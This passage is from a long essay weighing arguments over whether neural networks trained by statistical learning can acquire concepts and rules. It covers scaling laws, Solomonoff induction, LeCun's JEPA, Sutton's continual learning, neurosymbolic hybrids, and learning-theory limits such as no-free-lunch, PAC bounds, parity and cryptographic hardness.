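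The limit on the ideal predictor's total error does little to restrict when the errors occur, so some of its predictions can be odd. For example, it gives a higher probability to a 0 after a million 1s than after 982,093, because a million is easier to describe. Real data also contain both predictable and unpredictable parts. Bauwens and Kuznetsov discuss sequences in which every bit appears twice, so that every second bit is determined by the one before it, even if the other bits follow no rule. Earlier work had shown that the predictor's error on bits fixed by a computable pattern tends to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for some patterns the sum of these errors is still infinite. The sum of the squared errors is finite, but the bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern.

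K may also be enormous. The shortest program that generates human writing might have to include most of what people know, in which case the bound would allow a very large number of errors before the predictor did well.

Ordinary networks can be trained to behave more like an ideal predictor. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated data by running random programs, then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, to predict the output. Larger networks did better, and large transformers transferred some of what they had learned to other tasks. The largest networks of both kinds also matched the best possible predictor on a simpler family of data sources for which that predictor is known. The paper proves that training on data from random programs leads to Solomonoff's predictor, provided that the network can represent it and that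 training finds the right parameters. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions "unrealistic", and they are the points in dispute. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) proposes, as a hypothesis to investigate, that gradient descent itself approximates the ideal predictor during training.

A critic could even cite Solomonoff's predictor in support of the opposing view, because it searches through programs, and programs are symbolic. Skalse similarly says that most neural networks resemble fixed circuits, whereas an intelligent system needs hypotheses that are more like programs with variables. He notes that transformers may be overcoming this limitation. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can in principle run any program, but whether it will learn the right one is again a question of learnability.

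### The brain as an existence proof

Unlike the ideal predictor, the human brain exists. It is made of cells that pass signals to one another and change their connections with experience, and it acquires concepts, rules and causal models. Unless the brain does something uncomputable, a machine could do the same. A network of simple units can therefore contain the structure critics ask for. The brain is weaker evidence about artificial networks, which resemble it only loosely. The pseudonymous essayist gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, accepts that the brain may be an existence proof but calls most work on neural networks a caricature of neurobiology.

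A more damaging objection is that a baby's brain doesn't start with random connections. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare nervous systems for a world of objects and other animals, and may also have equipped them with variables and rules. On this view, the brain learns successfully because most of the structure was already there, and training a network from random parameters leaves out that important structure.

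The usual reply is that the brain's initial structure came from evolution, which also works without concepts. Genes vary at random, and those that help their carriers reproduce become more common. If this process produced the brain's initial structure, then trial and feedback can produce such structure without a designer who knows what is needed. Genes can also specify only a limited amount of structure. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, which comes to less than a gigabyte.

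I find no flaw in the reply as an answer to the claim that conceptual structure needs a designer, but it doesn't show that the structure is easy to find.

Natural selection acted on an immense number of organisms, and only one of the millions of species it produced does mathematics. A search that can produce intelligence may do so rarely, and only after a vast number of trials. Gradient descent also searches differently from evolution. It is faster because it calculates which way to change each parameter, but it is confined to the kind of network that its designers chose.

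In June 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker argued about how much such existence proofs show. In his opening essay, which Aaronson (2022) published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Pinker distinguishes two questions. The scientific question is whether people think as GPT-3 does, and the engineering question is whether enlarging such models is the way to better AI. On the scientific question, he points out that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children speak quite well after three years. On the engineering question, he doubts that larger models will stop making silly mistakes, because he thinks they lack a world model. He also thinks "general intelligence" is a meaningless phrase. He defines intelligence as the use of information to attain a goal in an environment, so there are as many intelligences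 as goals and environments.

Aaronson admits that he can't define general intelligence, but he thinks anyone would recognise it in a computer that simulated Einstein's brain neuron by neuron and ran it a thousand times faster. If thinking is computation, this is possible in principle, and building it is an engineering problem. Pinker replies that nobody is building AI that way and that Einstein was not a genius in many areas, including quantum physics and world affairs. He adds that a thousandfold speed-up barely helps with a search through scientific theories, because the number of theories grows exponentially with their complexity. Aaronson answers that the simulation would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through that search, and would also run faster.

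They continued in July in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine and recognise but correspond to nothing in nature. Aaronson replied that the birth canal, the need to move about and the supply of energy limited the size of the human brain, and that evolution never selected it for advanced mathematics. He saw no reason to think the brain was near the physical limit. He added that a 19th-century sceptic could have ridiculed the idea of one device that plays music, sends messages and does accounts.

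Aaronson has the stronger argument about what is possible, but his example gives little support to statistical learning. A simulated Einstein would copy a mind that evolution and a human life had already produced, and could learn from data only what Einstein's brain could. Pinker's objection that current methods aren't heading in that direction still holds, and Aaronson says that nobody knows the answer to the engineering question.

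### The bitter lesson and the scaling laws

The engineering evidence is mostly historical. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research. He found that researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power later overtook those programs. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

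Sutton's general methods include search as well as learning, and the program that beat the world champion at chess relied mainly on search. His history is therefore better evidence against building in knowledge by hand than for statistical learning. It also concerns which methods worked best, and a method can outperform its rivals for decades and still have a limit.

Gwern also offers an explanation for why neural networks looked so poor for so long. When computers are slow and data are scarce, a researcher can always do better by building in prior knowledge. The more general method then performs worst, attracts little money and gets a reputation for failure, until computing becomes cheap enough for a few enthusiasts to get undeniable results. If this is right, the weak results of the 1970s and 1980s are poor evidence of what networks can learn. But defenders of any unsuccessful method could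 say that it only needed faster computers, so the explanation is convincing only in hindsight.

Measurements since 2020 have made the argument more exact. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of language models fell smoothly as they increased the number of parameters, the amount of text or the computing power. These regularities are called scaling laws. For computing power, C, the law was roughly

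loss proportional to C^−0.05

provided that the network and the data grew to match. Ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* warns that the famous graphs of these laws look more encouraging than they should. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line can conceal steeply diminishing returns. The curves showed no sign of a wall over the range measured, but they also showed how expensive each further improvement would be.

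The loss is also an average over all text, so we can learn little from it about particular abilities. If one token in 100,000 were part of the answer to a long sum, a model that went from guessing to adding perfectly would lower its average loss by only about 0.00002. The loss curve could therefore look the same whether or not a model had gained a new ability.

The scaling hypothesis is the further claim that larger networks roughly like today's, with more data and computing power, will keep gaining abilities until they match or exceed people. The scaling laws don't imply this, because they predict only the loss. *will scaling work*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in December 2023, is a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The sceptic's first objection is that developers are about to run out of good text.

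Developers have since found other things to scale, chiefly reinforcement learning and the length of the chain of thought. By 2025 some analysts were arguing that the computing power used for the original next-token training had stopped growing, and that reinforcement learning improved models little for the computing power it used, with most of its benefit coming from longer chains of thought. Others replied that better algorithms multiply the effect of a given amount of computing power by about three each year and better hardware by about 1.4, which together make a factor of ten every 1.6 years. Models have kept improving, as the multiplication results of October 2026 show, but partly through changes in method. Their progress therefore supports statistical learning in general more than the idea that size alone is enough.

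### Why "eventually" is too weak

Skalse collects arguments against strong scaling, the view that enlarging present methods with minor changes will produce human-level AI, and says that none of them strongly refutes it. His most useful argument concerns the reasoning behind the view. Roughly, that reasoning is that a perfect predictor of text could answer any question as well as a person, and prediction improves steadily with scale, so a large enough model will eventually reach human level.

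Skalse points out that the same reasoning applies to a table that stores every passage it has seen and the words that followed. With enough data and memory, the table will also eventually predict text as well as anything can. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to store. If "in principle" allows unlimited resources, the table faces no barrier in principle, but nobody would try to build AI that way. Those who believe statistical learning has no such barrier therefore have to show that networks need only a practical amount of data and computing power.

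The argument also needs more than human-level prediction. According to Skalse, even the first GPT model predicted the next word better than people do, though it was nowhere near human ability in other respects. The argument must therefore rely on what happens as models approach the best possible prediction, where, under the scaling laws, each further improvement takes the most compute and data.

Skalse also gives several direct arguments, including that networks lack a language of thought, that they memorise more than they understand, and that they lose old knowledge when they learn new things. A commenter objected that most of these arguments would also rule out human intelligence, since brains too are finite networks that forget. Skalse replied that the brain is not a blank system trained by gradient descent. The commenter's objection counts against any claim that a network can't hold the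 necessary structure, but it leaves open whether gradient descent will produce that structure.

The lack of a theorem against human-level statistical learning is also weaker evidence than it may sound. Mathematicians have no agreed definition of human-level intelligence, so they could hardly prove that it is out of reach, or that it isn't. They can prove things about narrower tasks. For example, on standard assumptions, some rules that are short to write down would take any learner impossibly long to find. Nobody has shown that the concepts people use are among those rules. But predicting success would require knowing that trained networks have an inductive bias good enough to find those concepts with the available data and computing power. The universality theorems don't address that, and the record of scaling supports it only for the abilities that models have already acquired.

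## Middle views on where structure comes from

Many researchers agree with the critics that intelligence needs conceptual structure but still expect learning machines to have it. Some think training can produce this structure, perhaps with a different training signal, while others want engineers to add it. A group of cognitive scientists argues instead that symbols describe the problems people solve and that neural networks may describe how people solve them.

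### Learning to use symbols

Browning and LeCun, in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), agree with Marcus that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols. This takes precision, because doing the right operations in the wrong order can give the wrong answer. For example, (3 − 2) − 1 is 0, but 3 − (2 − 1) is 2. They disagree with Marcus about whether engineers have to build in that ability.

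The dispute repeats an older one about people. Nativists hold that people are born able to manipulate symbols, and that words and numerals grew out of this ability. Empiricists hold that people are born with general ways of learning, and that symbols are inventions that, like maps and rituals, helped them work together. On this view, someone doing a sum in their head is silently repeating what they learned to do aloud or on paper. Browning and LeCun favour the empiricists, though they sketch this history without proving it. If the empiricists are right, every person learned to use symbols without a built-in module for them.

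The two sides also interpret the same failures differently. The image generator DALL-E could draw a bearded philosopher in a tropical shirt, but when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. On Browning and LeCun's account, Marcus treats symbolic reasoning as all or nothing, so he takes such errors to show that the system doesn't grasp how sentences are built. If the ability comes in degrees, they show only that it is incomplete. The errors alone can't settle which interpretation is right, but it would help to know whether they become rarer with training, including on combinations unlike any in the training data.

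Browning and LeCun think a built-in module would do harm. Gradient descent needs small changes in the parameters to cause small changes in the output, but a rule's output either stays the same or jumps. Scientific American quotes LeCun as calling neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. That is too strong, because reinforcement learning scores whole attempts and needs no gradient through the module, and Mohsenvand trained a small language model to use an arithmetic module this way. Browning and LeCun's practical objection is better. Researchers had worked on hybrids since the 1980s, and many performed far worse than plain networks. Browning and LeCun don't think enlarging existing models will be enough either, and LeCun now wants to change what networks learn to predict.

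### Predicting descriptions instead of pixels

A model that predicts video pixel by pixel must predict every reflection and every moving leaf, although most of this detail is irrelevant and much of it is unpredictable. LeCun's JEPA, short for joint-embedding predictive architecture, predicts a description of the future instead. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sets out the steps. Let x be what the model has seen, such as a second of video in which a hand approaches a cup, and let y be the next second. A network called the encoder, f, turns each into a list of numbers:

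s = f(x)

t = f(y)

A second network, the predictor g, estimates t without seeing y:

p = g(s, c)

where c is any further information, such as the movement a robot is about to make. The loss measures the distance between p and t. The basic form in *VJEPA* (2026) is the sum of the squared differences. If t is (2, 1) and p is (2.1, 0.8), the loss is 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05, and gradient descent adjusts the networks to reduce it.

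Nobody specifies what the lists should contain. Recording an unpredictable flicker would only increase the loss, whereas the position of the cup is predictable and helps predict other things. LeCun expects useful structure to arise this way.

The loss can also be zero when the model has learned nothing, if the encoder gives (0, 0) for every video and the predictor always gives (0, 0) too. Researchers call this collapse. They can prevent it with a penalty that keeps the lists for different inputs apart, or by computing t with a slowly changing copy of the encoder that gradient descent doesn't adjust directly. *MA-JEPA* (2026) uses both methods.

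To plan, a robot can encode the present scene and its goal, run possible movement sequences through the predictor, and choose the one predicted to end closest to the goal. The system in *LeWorldModel* (2026) has only 15 million parameters and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an overview in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes a robot that used V-JEPA 2, a model of this type from Meta, to move objects it had not seen before on command.

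Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, prove a bound that links a JEPA's training error to how far its plans fall short of the best ones. Predicting descriptions isn't always better than predicting the raw input, because short descriptions leave out things that matter and long ones take more data to learn. In the paper's experiments, predicting descriptions was more robust when observations were unpredictable or planning was difficult.

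LeCun's criticism applies to language models, not to statistical learning in general. JEPA also uses gradient descent to fit neural networks to data, so if it succeeded where language models failed, that would be evidence against a limit in principle. JEPA would not satisfy Marcus, because its knowledge lies in the geometry of the lists rather than in explicit rules, as *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains. *ER-JEPA* (2026) combines the two objectives by training language models on both next-token prediction and a JEPA loss.

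LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Its chief executive warned that it was starting with fundamental research and would not have a product in three months (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). In July, LeCun still considered large language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). The results so far don't establish that they are. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that current models of the kind he prefers remain brittle, and according to Transformer, there is little hard evidence that scaling language models will stop working.

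### Learning from consequences

Richard Sutton wants to change the source of the data as well as the objective. In his interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued that language models learn what a person would say in a given situation, not what will happen as a result. In reinforcement learning as he describes it, an agent experiences a long stream of sensations, actions and rewards. Its knowledge consists of predictions about that stream, so it can check them. A robot that expects a door to open when it pushes will find out at once if the door is locked, whereas a language model that advises someone to push the door doesn't change its parameters when the advice fails.

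Patel objected that next-token prediction already predicts something and learns from the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, which is an action, not what the world does in response. Patel then pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked why reinforcement learning couldn't build on language models in other fields too. Sutton treated mathematics as a special case. He said that working out the consequences of known rules is computation, but an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world.

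Patel's best counterexample, from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, is seal hunting in the Arctic. It takes so many steps, from making the bait to processing the food so that it isn't poisonous, that nobody could reason them all out, and each generation must imitate the one before. Sutton agreed but called this a small thing on top of the trial and error that people share with squirrels. But as Patel said, no other animal makes semiconductors, so the part that other animals lack could matter most for human-level ability, even if it is small.

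Sutton also regards having a goal as the essence of intelligence, and says language models have no goals. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* reasonably replies that the goals could be someone else's, as they are for an intelligent servant.

By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), they object mainly that a language model's parameters stop changing once people are using it. The world is far more complicated than any mind, so every model of it is a rough approximation and needs continual correction. But correcting a network one example at a time tends to destroy what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton wants each parameter to have its own learned step size. For the same gradient, a parameter with a step size of 0.0001 moves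 a thousandth as far as one with a step size of 0.1, so a new example can leave most earlier learning intact. His algorithm, continual backprop, also keeps adding units with random weights, which give the network new candidate features.

These are changes to the learning algorithm, and Javed would happily use them to train a new language model from scratch. Sutton calls language models both a positive and a negative example of his bitter lesson, since they use enormous computing power but depend on a finite supply of human text. LeWorldModel learns a model and then plans with it, so Sutton goes too far in saying that nobody in the field has done this. Javed makes the narrower and more plausible claim that existing systems may predict the next second or millisecond, but don't plan with more abstract models they have discovered themselves.

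### Adding symbols by design

Advocates of neurosymbolic systems would rather build in some of the structure than rely on training to produce it. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, built such a system to explain people's mistakes on ARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

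In one puzzle, the solver must copy a framed patch, rotated or reflected in whichever of eight ways fits the coloured cells scattered around it. Some people just reflected the patch. The system receives the puzzle, a correct program for it, a description of the programming language and one of these wrong answers. A language model then suggests several sets of changes to the program, such as replacing the search through eight possibilities with a single reflection. A parser, which analyses the structure of code, deletes the lines that no longer affect the result, 14 in this case. An interpreter runs each changed program on the test grid, and the system keeps the program as a possible explanation only if its output exactly matches the person's answer.

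| Task | What does it | Kind of component |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest changes to the correct program | Language model | Neural |
| Delete lines that have no effect | Parser | Symbolic |
| Run each program and compare its output with the answer | Interpreter and a simple test | Symbolic |

The language model narrows the search, and running its guesses through the interpreter exposes the bad ones. On the 400 puzzles with human-written programs, the system reproduced 52.5% of the wrong attempts that LeGris and colleagues tried to explain. An exhaustive search through more than 16 million single-line changes reproduced only 25.8%, partly because many mistakes take several changes to reproduce. A match doesn't show that the person thought in those steps, and two different programs reproduce the median mistake.

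This check works because there is a known grid to compare with, which most problems outside puzzles don't have. People also designed the programming language, including its built-in operations for rotating and reflecting. According to *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025), the remaining problem is determining which symbols and program suit a task. A hybrid design therefore leaves part of the original question open. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), praises a hybrid that used nearly a hundred times less energy than a competing neural system, but admits that its designers built it for one purpose and that the approach is only a starting point.

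Sutton still thinks that adding hand-crafted symbols is "probably a mistake". *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), which favours having symbolic software check a network's output, accepts that a purely neural system could in principle meet the same criteria. The case for hybrid systems rests mainly on reliability and cost, and it can hold even if networks alone have no limit in principle.

### Symbols as a description of the problem

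In 2017, Brenden Lake helped draw up the list of human ingredients that machines lacked. He has since co-written *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), whose argument weakens the case for symbols. The paper starts from the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and what counts as a correct solution. The algorithmic level describes the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry them out. Marr used the example of a bird. Aerodynamics explains why its wings produce lift, while its feathers, muscles and bones explain how it flies.

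The network that learned addition with totals wrapping round to 0 after 112 shows why the levels matter. A schoolchild could solve the same problem by adding and then subtracting 113 if the total exceeds 112, but the network combines rotations. A symbolic description can therefore be correct about the problem without describing the procedure used to solve it.

Psychologists inferred that people use symbolic procedures because people combine familiar ideas, produce new sentences and learn quickly. Griffiths and colleagues argue that networks now do these things too, if imperfectly. For example, about 67% of the sentences generated by the early language model GPT-2 had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Such behaviour can therefore no longer establish that a mind uses symbols at the algorithmic level, because it could come from a network that approximates a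 grammar or a logic very well. Only a study of the network's internal workings could show whether it implements symbols.

Even an inductive bias can come from training. In meta-learning, a network practises on many small learning tasks. If the right categories in those tasks always depend on shape, the network comes to expect shape to matter in a new task, and the same happens with colour. Someone who saw only the new task might think this preference was built in.

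But all these networks learned from material that symbolic systems had produced, such as language, code and mathematics. Griffiths and colleagues regard this as a reason to keep symbols at the computational level. A critic could go further and ask how symbols first arose, when there was no one to copy them from. Browning and LeCun answer that our ancestors invented them gradually over the last two million years, but a network trained on finished texts skips that stage.

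The argument from levels weakens the claim that a machine needs symbols because people use them, since people may only approximate symbolic rules. But it doesn't imply that networks will approximate those rules as well as people do. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that networks still fall short of people in coherence, truthfulness and inductive bias.

### Good machines and poor models of people

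Image recognition is the clearest example of machines performing well without working as people do. In 2017, the last year of a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, 29 of the 38 teams were more than 95% accurate, which equalled or exceeded human performance. Yet Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), argue that image-classifying networks account for almost no findings from psychological research. Shown an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture, people see a cat, while networks often classify it by texture. In another experiment, researchers added pixels that indicated each photograph's category. The networks learned to use these pixels instead of the objects, even when there was only one and people could hardly see it.

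Some researchers defend networks as models of human vision because their internal activity helps to predict activity in the brain. Bowers and colleagues reply that a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one, although the two work differently. They also describe a network that relied on small patches of added pixels. When the patches were in suitable places, its activity resembled recordings from monkeys' brains about as closely as a normally trained network's did.

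Similar performance is therefore poor evidence of a similar mind. A machine can also be a poor model of the mind without being limited in what it can do, since these networks were poor models of human vision but excellent at sorting photographs. Bowers and colleagues also note that psychologists' own models can't identify objects in ordinary photographs, so a model can explain human vision well and still lack that ability.

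Differences between a network and people can still be a sign that the network will fail. A network that relies on an added pixel will fail when the pixel is removed, while a person would be unaffected. But the prediction needs testing, because some differences, such as representing digits on a prism, are harmless.

### Models that write and run code

A language model asked to multiply two long numbers may write a short program that an interpreter runs. Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), counts this in favor of symbolic AI, because he thinks calling code means using symbolic AI for an important part of the work. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Its leaked source code contains a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, which he considers classical symbolic AI. He says Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because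 of scaling. But he gives no comparison that would separate these explanations, such as running the same software with a weaker model. Browning and LeCun had earlier said that whether a deep-learning system is a hybrid because it needs code to run is just semantics.

Defenders of statistical learning can reply that the model learned to write the program. They can add, as Hinton argues, that it matters whether a system uses symbols correctly, not whether it contains them. Brooker (2025) sees no conflict with the bitter lesson, since letting a model generate and execute code doesn't build in people's ideas about their own thinking.

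Some evidence suggests that the learned part matters. The programmer Armin Ronacher suspects that recent Anthropic models practised with Claude Code's own tools during training. If so, Willison (2026) points out, they may make more mistakes with other programs' editing tools. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) classes models that use code as increasingly neurosymbolic, but warns that their reliability depends on which tools they select and how they combine the results.

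Both answers are right about different claims. The whole system is neurosymbolic, and its success is little evidence of what the network could calculate unaided. But when the model writes a correct program for a new problem, that is evidence against the claim that statistical learning can't produce correct use of rules, even though an interpreter runs the program. An interpreter is also a general tool, unlike Wei's grid of partial products, so adding one is closer to ordinary engineering. However, it can't correct the model's misunderstanding of a task, and will still run a program written for the wrong problem.

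## What learning theory rules out for any learner

Neural networks, hybrid systems and people all have to learn from data, and mathematicians have proved that there are things no learner can learn, or could learn only in an impossibly long time. Writers on AI often cite these theorems as limits on machines. But in the dispute over concepts and rules, a theorem supports the critics only if it applies to statistical learners and not to people.

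### No free lunch

Suppose every input is a string of three binary digits and every answer is 0 or 1. There are eight possible inputs, and 256 functions that assign an answer to each. A learner sees the answers to seven inputs. Two functions fit those answers, one giving 0 for the eighth input and the other giving 1. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right for one function and wrong for the other, so its average accuracy on the eighth input is 50%. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved general versions of this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorems. On average over all possible functions, every learner does equally well on inputs it has not seen.

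The proof doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it applies to people too. The same is true of E. Mark Gold's theorem about learning grammars and of the proofs that observation alone often can't reveal causes. Since people do learn, the weak point must be the averaging, which counts every function equally. Most functions have no pattern. There are 1,048,576 possible inputs of 20 binary digits, and the only way to write down a typical function is to list about a million answers. Of the 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ functions, fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ have a description shorter than 1,000 binary digits. So the average is almost entirely over functions that nobody would want to learn.

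A learner that expects regularities does better than random guessing in a world that has them. Suppose each of the seven known answers matches the majority of the digits in its input. A learner that prefers simple rules will predict that the eighth does too, and will usually be right wherever simple rules are more common than simple rules with one arbitrary exception. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) treats the success of automatic learning as a contingent fact about the universe. Anyone who expects it to fail on some subject therefore needs evidence about the actual world, because a theorem about all possible worlds is not enough.

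The no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learner needs an inductive bias, but the bias need not consist of concepts or rules. A convolutional network's tolerance for shifts in position, for example, helps it a great deal in learning from photographs.

### How many examples are enough

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a standard for learning that is now known as PAC, for "probably approximately correct". The learner doesn't have to find the exact rule. It has to find, with high probability, a rule that is nearly always right. A standard result gives a number of examples that is enough:

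m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of examples, H is the set of rules the learner considers, and |H| is the number of rules in H. The error rate allowed on new cases is ε, and δ is the allowed chance that the learner ends up with a rule worse than that. The result assumes that the true rule is in H and that the examples come at random and independently from the same source as the new cases. The learner can then pick any rule in H that fits all the examples.

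The proof is short. A bad rule, meaning one with an error rate above ε, has a chance below 1 − ε of fitting one random example. Its chance of fitting all m examples is therefore below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is below |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

The formula gives a number of examples that is guaranteed to be enough, though fewer may do. With ε at 0.01, doubling the number of rules under consideration adds only about 69 examples. But if the learner rules nothing out, so that H contains every function of 100 binary digits, the formula gives a number larger than the number of possible inputs, which is the no-free-lunch result again. Even a weak bias can bring the number down to a practical size.

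### Parity

But a rule can be hard to find even when there are enough examples to determine it. The standard illustration is parity. Someone secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of 100 binary digits. The answer is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s in those positions, and 0 otherwise. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible choices, so ln|H| is about 69.3. With ε and δ both at 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, and the formula gives about 7,400 examples.

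Ordinary algebra finds the rule quickly. Let wᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to the secret choice and 0 if it doesn't. Every example is then an equation about the w's, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Take strings of three digits, and suppose that 110 gives 1, 011 gives 1 and 111 gives 0. The equations are

w₁ + w₂ = 1

w₂ + w₃ = 1

w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the last leaves w₃ = 1. Then w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 1, so the secret positions are the first and the third. For 100 digits, the same elimination takes roughly a million steps. Slightly more than 100 random examples are nearly always enough to determine the secret positions exactly.

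In 1993, Michael Kearns described a more restricted kind of learner, which makes statistical queries instead of seeing individual examples. Each query is a request for an average over the whole source, and the reply is accurate to within some tolerance. The learner might ask how often the first digit and the answer are both 1. If the secret choice has at least two positions, the reply is a quarter for every digit, whether or not the digit matters. Guessing doesn't help either, because the learner can't tell when it is getting close. A guess that includes 49 of 50 secret positions agrees with the right answer on exactly half of all strings, just as a completely wrong guess does.

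Avrim Blum, Kearns and colleagues proved this in 1994. At a tolerance of 0.001, a learner may be able to rule out at most a million parity functions with each query. There are about 10³⁰ of them, so in the worst case it needs about 10²⁴ queries. A finer tolerance doesn't solve the problem, because estimating an average to within 10⁻¹² takes about 10²⁴ examples. Either the number of queries or the precision has to grow exponentially with the number of digits.

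This matters because each step of gradient descent usually averages over a batch of examples. If the batches are large and the arithmetic has limited precision, each step makes one statistical query per parameter. A network with a billion parameters that trains for a million steps makes 10¹⁵ queries, a billionth of the number needed to learn 100-digit parity. Unlike Marcus's proof about copying, this argument doesn't depend on which weights the network shares.

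The theorem doesn't cover every form of gradient descent. A gradient from one example at high precision can reveal the whole example, and an average over a million can't. In 2021 Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues proved that with small enough batches and fine enough precision, gradient descent can imitate any efficient learning method, elimination included. But they did it with a network that they had constructed for the purpose. When Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained ordinary networks on parity in 2017, the networks did no better than guessing once the strings reached about 30 digits. (Transformers have difficulties of their own with parity, some of them to do with expressivity.)

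A known, fast method finds this rule from a few hundred examples, but ordinary training won't find it. This is the nearest thing in learning theory to the limit that critics have in mind, but it doesn't separate people from machines. Someone who looked through 7,400 strings of 100 digits would see no pattern. A mathematician who suspected a parity rule could write down the equations and solve them by elimination, a method she had learned from other people. A language model that suspects parity can also write a program to do the elimination, if it has access to an interpreter. The theorem limits only what training on those examples can put into a model's parameters, so an already trained model may still be able to work out the rule when the examples are in its input.

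The difficulty also disappears if the data include the intermediate steps, such as the running parity after every position. The learner can then estimate how often the running parity stays the same at position 37, which is always if the position doesn't matter and half the time if it does. A hundred of these averages, even rough ones, give the complete rule. Bai and colleagues' network needed the same kind of help with multiplication.

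Parity also differs from most things people learn in giving no partial clues. Feathers, for example, are good evidence that an animal is a bird even when a learner knows nothing else about it, and the learner can improve from there. Parity is manageable when the secret choice is small. If only three of the 100 positions matter, a learner can test all 161,700 possibilities.

### Noise and secret keys

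One wrong answer in the data can spoil the result of elimination. If 10% of the answers are wrong, at random, a set of 100 equations is entirely correct about once in 38,000 tries. A computer could keep drawing new sets until one produced a rule that fitted most of the remaining data. With 1,000 digits and 1,000 equations, the chance of a set with no errors is below one in 10⁴⁵. Cleverer methods exist, but their running time still grows almost exponentially with the number of digits, even though the number of examples that would determine the rule remains modest.

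Kearns introduced statistical queries because they cope with noise much better. When a known fraction of the answers are wrong, an average over thousands of examples changes in a predictable way, so the learner can correct for it. Real data contain plenty of errors, so for most purposes a method that tolerates them is more useful than one that can solve noise-free parities. No known learner solves large parities with noise in a reasonable time, and cryptographers are confident enough that this problem is hard to base codes on it.

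Codes provide more general examples. A modern cipher uses a secret key, often of 128 binary digits, to turn a message into something that looks random. Each key defines a rule for scrambling messages, so a key of that length gives 2¹²⁸ possible rules. If a learner wants to predict one digit of the output, about 9,300 examples are enough to determine a good rule, with ε and δ at 0.01 as before. But nobody knows a way of finding it that is much faster than trying the keys, which would take about 10¹³ years at 10¹⁸ keys a second. In 1989 Kearns and Valiant proved that, if breaking certain codes is as hard as presumed, no efficient learner, whatever form its hypotheses take, can learn every rule that a small network of simple threshold units with only a few layers can compute.

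These proofs assume that P and NP are different classes of problems, which nobody has proved. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly. Sudoku is in NP because a completed grid is easy to check, but solving a large one seems to require a lot of trial and error. If P and NP were the same, some algorithm would break the best encryption and automate the proofs of mathematical theorems (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Most researchers believe that P and NP differ.

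If P and NP do differ, people can't learn ciphers from examples either. This limit hasn't held AI back much in practice. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes a situation where AI and other advances have delivered most of the benefits of P = NP while codes remain unbroken. The problems people most want solved seem to have structure that a good cipher is designed to lack.

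### The Ingenia theorem

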